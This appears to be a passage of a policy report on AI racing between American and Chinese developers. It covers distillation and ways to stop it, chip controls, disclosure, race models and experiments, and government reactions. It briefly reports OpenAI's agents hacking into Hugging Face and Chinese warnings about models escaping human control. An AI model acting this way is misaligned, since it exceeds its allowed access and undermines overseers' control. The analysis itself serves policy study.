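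Beren thinks Chinese companies could manage without access to American models. American companies pay experts to write worked solutions, and Chinese companies could hire their own. Beren also argues that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, where a company's own engineering matters more. But according to CNAS, China's industry for producing expert data is still underdeveloped. If both are right, losing access to American models would hurt Chinese companies most at first, then less as they built up that industry.

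Distillation probably helps more with some skills than others. Lambert writes that a company with no way of its own to train a skill can gain a lot from a small amount of copied data, but he doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese companies' later training. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation works badly on long tasks, partly because copying good behaviour doesn't teach a model to recover from mistakes. That would fit AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short hacking problems, though other explanations fit too. The same paper considers it an open question how long private data can protect a leader.

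Suppose a third of the partly dependent follower's copying in the model is distillation. Ending distillation would reduce *b* from 0.15 to 0.1, and if the leader kept going, its lead would eventually grow from four months to six. But the one-third share is a guess, and if the share were smaller, distillation would matter little.

### Attempts to stop it

Anthropic responded by monitoring prompts for suspicious patterns, tightening checks on the accounts that distillers often use, and sharing information with other companies. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the American agencies recommended similar measures, including changing a model's responses when a provider suspects distillation.

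*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) presents an economic model in which a large enough penalty deters all distillation if the leader can reliably detect it. But detection can be difficult. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. An American court may also be unable to enforce a penalty against a Chinese company.

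Many people use models through cloud companies, which may promise not to share customers' prompts with the developer. CNAS points out that a distiller can spread its requests across several providers, each of which sees only part of the campaign. More checks would also annoy honest customers. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

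The leader could instead offer its best model only through its own products, or not at all. Lambert thinks a leading company is unlikely to stop selling direct access to its models. A leader planning to pause might reconsider, though, because followers will go on learning from its released models after it stops.

### Theft and departing staff

Stolen weights would close much of the gap at once. If a partly dependent follower four units behind steals a model one unit behind the leader's best, and the leader then stops, the follower needs only 2.1 months to catch up instead of 6.1. It may need even less time if the stolen model speeds up its research. CNAS notes that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, but that distillation gets around these protections because it requires only the model's outputs.

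Ideas are harder to protect. An engineer who changes jobs may know which expensive experiments failed, and that knowledge could save the new employer months without anyone copying a file. The reader who commented on Lambert's post compared this to the early computer industry, where people carried knowledge from one company to the next.

Staff movement probably matters most between American competitors, since their employees can change companies without changing countries. A pause might increase it, because researchers who want to build stronger models could take their knowledge to a company that is still building them. It would help if the leader had interesting safety work ready for these researchers before pausing.

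### Rented and imported chips

Chips mainly increase *a*, the progress a follower makes by itself, so their benefits continue after the leader stops. But Chinese companies still depend on foreign chips, which gives the American government a way to slow their progress.

Chinese developers have avoided import restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to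 rented overseas chips.

The expectation is at least consistent with Moonshot's recent record. It released Kimi K2.5 in January and announced Kimi K3 about six months later, in July. But releasing half as often doesn't necessarily mean progressing half as fast, since each release could be a larger improvement. If losing chips did halve the partly dependent follower's own progress, from 0.4 to 0.2, the follower would need 9.2 months instead of 6.1 to catch a leader that had stopped.

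Chinese chips probably couldn't fill the gap quickly. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't measure either country's total computing power.

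Anthropic argues that distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits distillation. Lambert sees distillation as a substitute for chips, because a company with money but too few chips can pay to generate training data with a competitor's model. Both can be true, because a company needs chips to train on the data but needs fewer if somebody else's computers produce it. Tighter chip controls could therefore make distillation more attractive while reducing what a company can do with it.

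### Matching China's pace

If followers mostly depend on the leader, an early slowdown may have smaller drawbacks than supporters of a late pause suggest. The AI Futures Project's roadmap describes one version of such a slowdown, "China match", in which American companies would advance only about as fast as China would by default. They might never stop entirely, or they might match China's pace until their systems were nearly ready for a handoff and then pause.

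The roadmap recommends considering this only if American companies coordinate, their security is poor, and China's own research is slow enough that leaked models and algorithms drive most of its progress.

Suppose dangerous AI is 12 units beyond the leader's present level, and the leader will pause when it gets there. The leader would take 12 months at full speed and 24 at half speed, so going at half speed would give everyone an extra year to prepare.

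If the follower only copies, this tradeoff favors the leader. The leader could pause for 8.3 months after a full-speed advance before the follower came within half a unit, compared with about 5.5 months after a half-speed advance. It gives up less than three months at the end to gain 12 months at the start.

If the follower is partly dependent, the leader's slower advance reduces the pause from 6.1 months to 1.7. In the earlier example, AI made late safety research ten times as fast, so the lost 4.4 months would equal 44 months of ordinary work. Safety research would have to go nearly four times as fast as normal throughout the extra year to make up for that. An independent follower would overtake the slowed leader after eight months and reach the dangerous level eight months before the leader does.

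The leader would still be better off with good security. If it could stop every leak to the partly dependent follower, it could slow down to 0.4 units a month, the follower's own speed, and keep its whole four-unit lead. The roadmap's point is that a leader that can't stop the leaks loses less by slowing down than it might think.

Coordination among American companies is essential because the leader's closest American competitor was at most about six weeks behind on public scores in October. If the leader alone slowed to match China's pace, that competitor would overtake it, and Chinese companies could then copy the competitor. No one knows how fast China would progress without American models and ideas. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese companies largely rely on American progress, while Beren thinks people exaggerate how much those companies depend on distillation. American companies could test this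 by slowing down a little and watching whether Chinese companies slowed down too, ideally while AI was still too weak for a mistake to be disastrous.

### What different disclosures give away

A leader can also control how much followers learn by choosing what to publish.

Disclosure most clearly helps followers when the leader publishes methods for making AI more capable. The leader already has these methods, so publishing them mostly helps everyone else, especially competitors with enough chips to use them immediately. A rival will probably adopt whatever works and may publish improvements in return. This may be a good exchange under Plan A, but a leader relying on its lead would lose part of that lead.

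Safety techniques can benefit everyone if competitors adopt them, which is most likely when the techniques cost little or improve the competitors' products. But techniques that improve products may also speed up the race. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful.

This overlap is why Karnofsky wanted Magma to share selectively, telling cautious developers some things privately and withholding them from the rest. He left open how Magma would decide who counts as cautious. A leader might be tempted to favor its business partners, and every company it tells has employees who may later leave and take the information with them.

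Evidence of danger helps governments prepare, shows other developers which safeguards failed and may persuade a rival to take more care. But the rival may mainly conclude that the technology works, as with Magma's frightening demonstration. A company can reduce this problem by describing what its AI did and how the safeguards failed without explaining how it trained the model. The company may also be tempted to leave out embarrassing details. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered the main findings of OpenAI's report and what OpenAI had omitted.

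Capability results help customers and forecasters, but a high score also gives followers a target by showing that something is possible. A public release gives them a model to learn from as well. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without selling it, competitors learned what was possible but couldn't openly buy the model's answers.

### Secrecy and outside evaluators

A leader worried about what disclosure gives away might develop its most powerful AI in secret. That could preserve some of its lead, at least until somebody stole the model or left with the ideas. But fewer people could find mistakes in its safety work, and governments and defenders would have less time to prepare. A small group inside the company would also make decisions that affected everyone else, with little outside scrutiny.

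Even modest secrecy can hinder safety research. Lambert notes that some prominent early research on reasoning models relied on the reasoning that Google's Gemini used to show. Google soon hid it, probably for fear of distillation. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for followers to copy the model and for independent researchers to check its reasoning.

Outside evaluators who work inside companies offer a partial solution. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an agreement that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within agreed limits, although OpenAI can redact confidential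 information and ask for delays.

Such evaluators could warn the public that an unreleased model was dangerous without revealing how to build it. Their warnings should also be more credible than the company's, because the evaluators have no product to sell. METR works with both companies, so it might eventually be able to compare their private models, which would give a much better idea of how far ahead the leader is. It is less certain that competitors would behave more safely if they knew the size of the lead.

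The arrangements still depend on the companies' cooperation. Delaying a report by several weeks might be reasonable if publishing it sooner would help attackers, but the delay could use up the whole lead over the nearest American competitor. Followers could still learn from a published report that a new capability was possible, even if the evaluators left out how the company achieved it.

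## What race models and experiments say about rivals' responses

In one of the first formal models of an AI race, disaster becomes more likely when rivals know how far apart they are.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

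Suppose there are two such enemies, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival can overtake it by cutting enough safety. The stronger team can deter this only by keeping its own safety level no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.2 therefore means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the average risk of disaster is 67 percent.

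If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. Information makes the race safer when the lead is more than 0.5, but three quarters of leads are smaller than that. Halving the enmity between the teams reduces the risk to 42 percent with full information and to zero with no information.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) returned to the subject in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models how much rivals invest in safety when their capabilities differ and they have incomplete information about those capabilities. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite both papers for the point that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. The leading American companies are roughly in that position.

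### When a pause serves both sides

Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. When the lead equals the uncertainty, the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning.

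In one race model, a state that wins has an 85 percent chance of keeping its AI under control if it raced and a 100 percent chance if it paused. Racing against a state that has paused gives a boost of 0.15/σ, which equals 1 when σ is 0.15. At that value, the frontrunner's chance of winning falls to 50 percent if only it pauses and rises to 88 percent if only it races.

A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing control of the AI gives both states a payoff of −*C*. Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *C* is 2.5. If both states pause, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.27, its chance of winning. If it races alone, it wins half the time, but the risk of disaster reduces its expected payoff to 0.24, so it pauses too. If *C* is only 1.8, its expected payoff from racing alone is 0.29, so it races.

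Their formulas give the following results for an uncertainty of 0.15:

| Situation | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.15, winner takes all | *C* below 1.6 | Only the laggard races | *C* above 2.1 |
| No lead, winner takes all | *C* below 1.1 | Both race or both pause | *C* above 3.9 |
| Lead of 0.15, half the winner's advantage | *C* below 0.3 | Only the laggard races | *C* above 0.5 |

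When the states are level, each would pause under a wide range of conditions if it trusted the other to do the same, so diplomacy could help. It would help less when one state is behind and wants to race whatever the frontrunner does. Reducing the winner's advantage helps in that case, because the laggard has less to gain by overtaking.

The thresholds don't look very demanding. A government that considers losing control of superintelligence more than four times as bad as a safe win is good would pause in all three situations. But each government acts on its own estimate of *C*, and Roussel and colleagues conclude only that a stable moratorium may be closer than commonly assumed. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

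The model also makes a moratorium unusually attractive because it assumes that, after a mutual pause, one of the states still wins the race and its AI is perfectly safe. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for decades and still leave some risk at the end. A government that expected this would need a stronger reason to pause.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

Roussel and colleagues find that states become more willing to pause as the potential disaster gets worse. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) finds the opposite in a race where both sides are ready to deploy.

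Suppose deploying an AI costs 10 and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first side to deploy gains 40 and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose 200. Deploying first has an expected value of 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10, or −18. Coming second has an expected value of −0.2 × 200, or −40, because the rival's AI carries the same risk. Each side therefore wants to deploy first, even though it expects to lose.

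If the cost of disaster doubles to 400, the expected values fall to −58 and −80, but deploying first is still better by 22. The cost of disaster doesn't affect the choice because it reduces both values equally. In this example, a side will deploy to get ahead of its rival whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. Without a rival, it would wait until the prize was worth at least 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

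This result depends on assuming that if one side waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead there is some chance that waiting would lead both sides to hold back, with a payoff of zero. If a disaster means a loss of 200, waiting is better when that chance is above 55 percent. With a loss of 400, the threshold falls to about 28 percent. A worse disaster then encourages restraint, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' paper. The two papers differ mainly on whether one side's restraint can prevent the disaster or only change who causes it.

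Tan's race gets worse when a company thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If the company thinks its rival's AI has only a 60 percent chance of being safe, coming second is worth −80, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 22 to 62. If the loss from a disaster is 400, that advantage is 102, so the more such a company fears a disaster, the more eager it is to deploy. This is an extreme version of the argument that holding back only hands the lead to somebody worse.

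One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example with a disaster cost of 200, guaranteeing the loser about 44 percent of the value of safe AI would stop either side from deploying before deployment was worthwhile for the two sides combined. Tan also considers requiring a large deposit from whichever side deploys first, which it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice the cost of disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay, but a smaller deposit would still help. Tan doesn't expect a limited accident to stop the race, since the winner would still take everything.

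Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's analysis. If the leader can see that its rival is years from a usable system, it can wait. But a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that laggards fear coming second less near the end of the race.

### Pacing when rivals can react

The players in all these models have few opportunities to respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens.

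A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Suppose that full speed is one unit of capability per unit of time, that safety advances at half that speed, and that each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains an extra half unit of capability per unit of time, and each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If a firm races while its rival's speed stays the same, its profits grow faster by 0.5 × 2, or 1.

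The firms compare these gains with the risk of disaster per unit of time:

- If the risk is below 0.5, both firms profit more from racing, and they can't sustain a slower pace.
- If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both would be better off keeping pace with safety, but each still wants to race if it expects the other to race regardless.
- If the risk is above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

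In the middle range, the outcome depends on the firms' expectations. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm starts slightly ahead, slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. If the rival races throughout, the slowdown reduces the leader's expected profits by about 1.5 percent. If the rival is willing to slow down after catching up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety.

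The follower doesn't slow down until it has caught up, so the leader has to give up its lead to establish a safe pace. This is quite different from the plan to stay ahead and use the lead to work on safety, and closer to Plan A, which lets followers catch up. A leader whose systems are already far ahead of safety may prefer to race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the two thresholds would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4.

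Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose each firm can see only its rival's deployed systems, and deployment comes some time after development. A firm could then race secretly until it released the first of its new systems. If safety advances at half of full speed, six months of secret racing builds a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. The cheater keeps this lead even if its rival then starts racing too.

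The firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. With a constant risk of 0.6 whenever capability is ahead of safety, and Fudenberg and Koh's example values for everything else, pacing survives only if the delay is below about 0.09 units of time. With a risk of 0.9, it survives a delay of up to about 0.61. If the risk is above the upper threshold, pacing survives any delay, and if it is below the lower one, pacing fails even with transparency. The units are arbitrary, so these figures can't show whether the six-week gap between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement was too long.

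Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by revealing internal progress before deployment. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to contradict this, but its teams choose their safety levels only once. They can use information to decide how much safety to cut, but they can't promise to slow down if their rival does. Firms that can keep reacting to each other can also use information to detect cheating. Revealing capabilities is therefore most likely to help if companies already have some understanding with each other about pace and keep reporting their progress. A single announcement that the race is close could easily make things worse.

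### Three companies and one slowdown

Most of these models have only two players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A disaster at any company destroys the future value of all three.

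In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the companies' joint value would cut the research share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 percent. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47 percent.

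To explain the difference, Gan asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before the companies accepted it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing company demands about 8.3 points, which has three parts:

- 0.25 points because the company would rather have its profits sooner.
- 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger it creates.
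- 7.5 points because a delay reduces its chance of winning the commercial prize.

The share of the race attributed to competition for the prize depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing competition first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, which makes it look like by far the biggest cause. If companies already count all the danger they create, removing competition closes only the last 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the original risk of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

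Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend exactly 50 percent on research. The breakdown is therefore based on an assumed race rather than measurements of a real one. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that figure.

Gan's most relevant result for a leader concerns what happens when one of the three companies slows down alone:

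| Careful company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals start at 50 percent, so they slow down a little in all three cases. The careful company's restraint achieves only 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would if it bound everyone.

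Rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is large compared with what each company would be worth without it. With two companies, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much as each company without it, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. So as the number of companies grows, the leader has less reason to hope that others will follow its example. More companies also make the race faster in the main scenario, where two would spend 11 percent on research and four would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows.

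Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. It could still reduce the risk if audits led companies to use more of their computing power for safety. If each company raised that share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the companies would also raise the share they use for capabilities from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

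In Gan's model, if audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would again race faster, which would cancel about 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work, so an audit that stopped a dangerous training run could do more good than these figures suggest.

### People in a race

These models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each person played a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

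In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything gained from the race, but the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

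In a typical nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 7 each. But even players who understood the danger had a reason to make one unsafe choice, because against an always-safe opponent it would win them the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an expected 99 units.

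After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found almost no difference. They had also expected people's general attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but found no evidence of this. They added the 10 percent group later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

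The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis and is weaker than it sounds. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about 34 percent. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either would then have a 57 percent chance of choosing unsafe development. The result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and only after adjusting for the player's first choice (*p* = 0.113 without the adjustment). After a player had made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

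In the same analysis, the opponent's last move was a better predictor. After an unsafe choice by the opponent, the odds of an unsafe response were about 83 percent higher, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. People may have been retaliating, trying to keep up or copying what seemed to work. The experiment can't separate these explanations or prove that the opponent's move caused the response. Still, the result gives a leader some reason to think that rivals will notice its behavior as well as the size of its lead.

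Companies have boards, regulators and far more than £2 at stake, so they may behave differently. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, so the results can't show whether people would be more careful if one player's recklessness could ruin both, which is the central danger in the formal models.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human average of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

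The averages hide large differences between the models. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it reacted to the risk far more than people did. Claude Sonnet 5 was more like the human players, in that its opponent's last move best predicted its choices.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. When the researchers told it to play a character who liked taking risks, the pattern reversed, and the rates were 63 percent in the lead and 50 percent in last place. This may be partly because unsafe choices put players in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to its choices. Adding players didn't steadily raise or lower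 either model's rate of unsafe choices.

The models may not have understood the game well enough for their moves to count as strategy. The researchers tested comprehension in a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Instructions to play a cautious or a risk-loving character also changed the behaviour of the models tested by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company asked a language model how to respond to a rival, the wording of the request might affect the advice more than the rival's position would.

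### Which results hold up

The formal models agree most clearly that restraint is easier when there is less to gain from getting ahead. This holds whether they represent the gain as enmity between teams, a state's strategic advantage, a winner-takes-all prize or faster-growing profits. A leader that can credibly promise to share the benefits of AI may therefore slow its rivals more than one that only warns them about the danger. None of the experiments varied the size of the prize, so nobody has tested this prediction with people playing this game.

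The effect of danger on rivals' behaviour depends more on a model's assumptions. Greater danger encourages restraint if slowing down makes a disaster less likely. It has no such effect in Tan's race, where somebody else immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. A leader that wants its warnings to change rivals' behaviour should therefore also show that a joint slowdown is possible, for example by supporting inspections.

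A slowdown by the leader alone has the least predictable effect. Depending on the model, it can lead to a safe equilibrium, produce a modest response or encourage a laggard to race. The case for it is strongest in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where the leader loses little if its rival doesn't respond and gains a lot if the rival does. But that calculation assumes a single rival. A leading American company has competitors a few weeks behind it and Chinese developers several months behind them, and these may react differently to the same slowdown.

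None of the race models includes a company that publishes open-weight models, like Z.ai or Moonshot. Such a company may benefit from a release even if it never comes first. Gan considers open source only in an ideal form, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. Nobody can then get ahead, so the companies slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that real releases come with a delay, that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. The ideal form is also very different from a race in which a trailing company publishes its weights while the leaders keep theirs secret.

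The models also leave out followers' dependence on the leader. Fudenberg and Koh's follower can race at full speed even when the leader has stopped and there is nothing new to copy. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 27 to 50 percent if the frontrunner pauses alone. If the laggard relied on the frontrunner's ideas and got only half that boost, its chance would rise to 38 percent. It would then join a pause once *C* was above about 0.9, instead of 2.1. So if followers depend heavily on the leader, these models probably overstate the difficulty of restraint.

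Followers' dependence on the leader also complicates the case for transparency. In these models, when the leader reveals a capability, rivals learn only how advanced the leader is. The models leave out the help that disclosure gives followers, so they can't be used to weigh that help against the information's value for agreeing on a safe pace.

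## How China and other governments have responded

Governments have more options than the players in models of an AI race. In the same month, a government can warn about AI in a speech, draft a law that slows it down and fund a data center that speeds it up. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. By early December, no major government appeared to have responded by slowing its own country's AI development. The American and Chinese governments both paid more attention to security and started talking to each other, while still trying to build stronger AI.

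### The spring cyber warnings

The clearest official reaction to Mythos came from Washington. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". He almost certainly meant Mythos Preview. During the visit, he said the US government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when to release their next models, and that the United States and China would work on a protocol to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

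Here, more than timing suggests a cause. Official talks with China about AI had lapsed in 2025, a senior official pointed to one new model, and he wanted to discuss the danger Anthropic had just disclosed. But officials had been planning Trump's visit since before the Mythos announcement, so the two leaders might have discussed AI anyway. Anthropic's disclosure also probably mattered more than its restraint in releasing the model, since Bessent could have said much the same thing if the company had published the same test results and sold the model to everyone.

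The US government was mostly concerned with Anthropic, the company that had raised the alarm. In June, Axios reported that the administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while Z.ai had just published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans for cutting each other off. If governments respond to a disclosure by restricting the leading developer but not its followers, the next company with something alarming to report has a reason to keep quiet.

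In China, the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May, a month after the Mythos announcement. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The timing is weak evidence that Mythos caused the guidelines, because several agencies probably need more than a month to agree on such rules, and these rules deal with agents in general rather than models that build exploits.

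The link is much clearer in an article by State Security Minister Chen Yixin, published on 13 September. Chen named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security in all areas. A leading developer's disclosure thus helped prompt a rival state to pay attention to its defences, as supporters of an adaptation buffer would hope. But Chen wrote five months after Anthropic's announcement, by which time anyone could download GLM-5.3.

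### Chinese warnings about losing control

Chinese officials were already worried about losing control of AI. A safety framework released in September 2024 under the cyberspace regulator's guidance did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, seeking power and competing with humans for control. A revision a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a newer framework that warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control.

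The strongest warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, and adds that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

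The warning takes up a sentence or two of a long essay. 青原 gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, military AI and the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay also criticises unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls.

Later that month, *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) proposed remedies in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together"). The article said governments should draw safety red lines but leave industry room to experiment, and each country should choose its own form of regulation. Because rival blocs can't agree on much in the short term, it recommended that they start with less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. This is a sensible way to build trust between suspicious governments, but it is slow, and limits on frontier training would presumably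 come near the end. If an intelligence explosion is as close as some American companies fear, it might begin before governments agree on those limits.

Official commentators had also been unwilling to recommend a slowdown after OpenAI's disclosure in July. 钟言 (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), compares OpenAI's models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary treats loss of control as a real danger and calls for clear limits on what agents may decide and records of what they do, but it rejects halting AI development. It presents the break-in as an example of what happens when the United States leaves safety to the market, so OpenAI's disclosure gave China an argument for its own approach.

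### Beijing's answer to a proposed slowdown

In September, Beijing had to respond to an explicit proposal from Amodei. He wrote on 12 September that leading companies must improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed support. But he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

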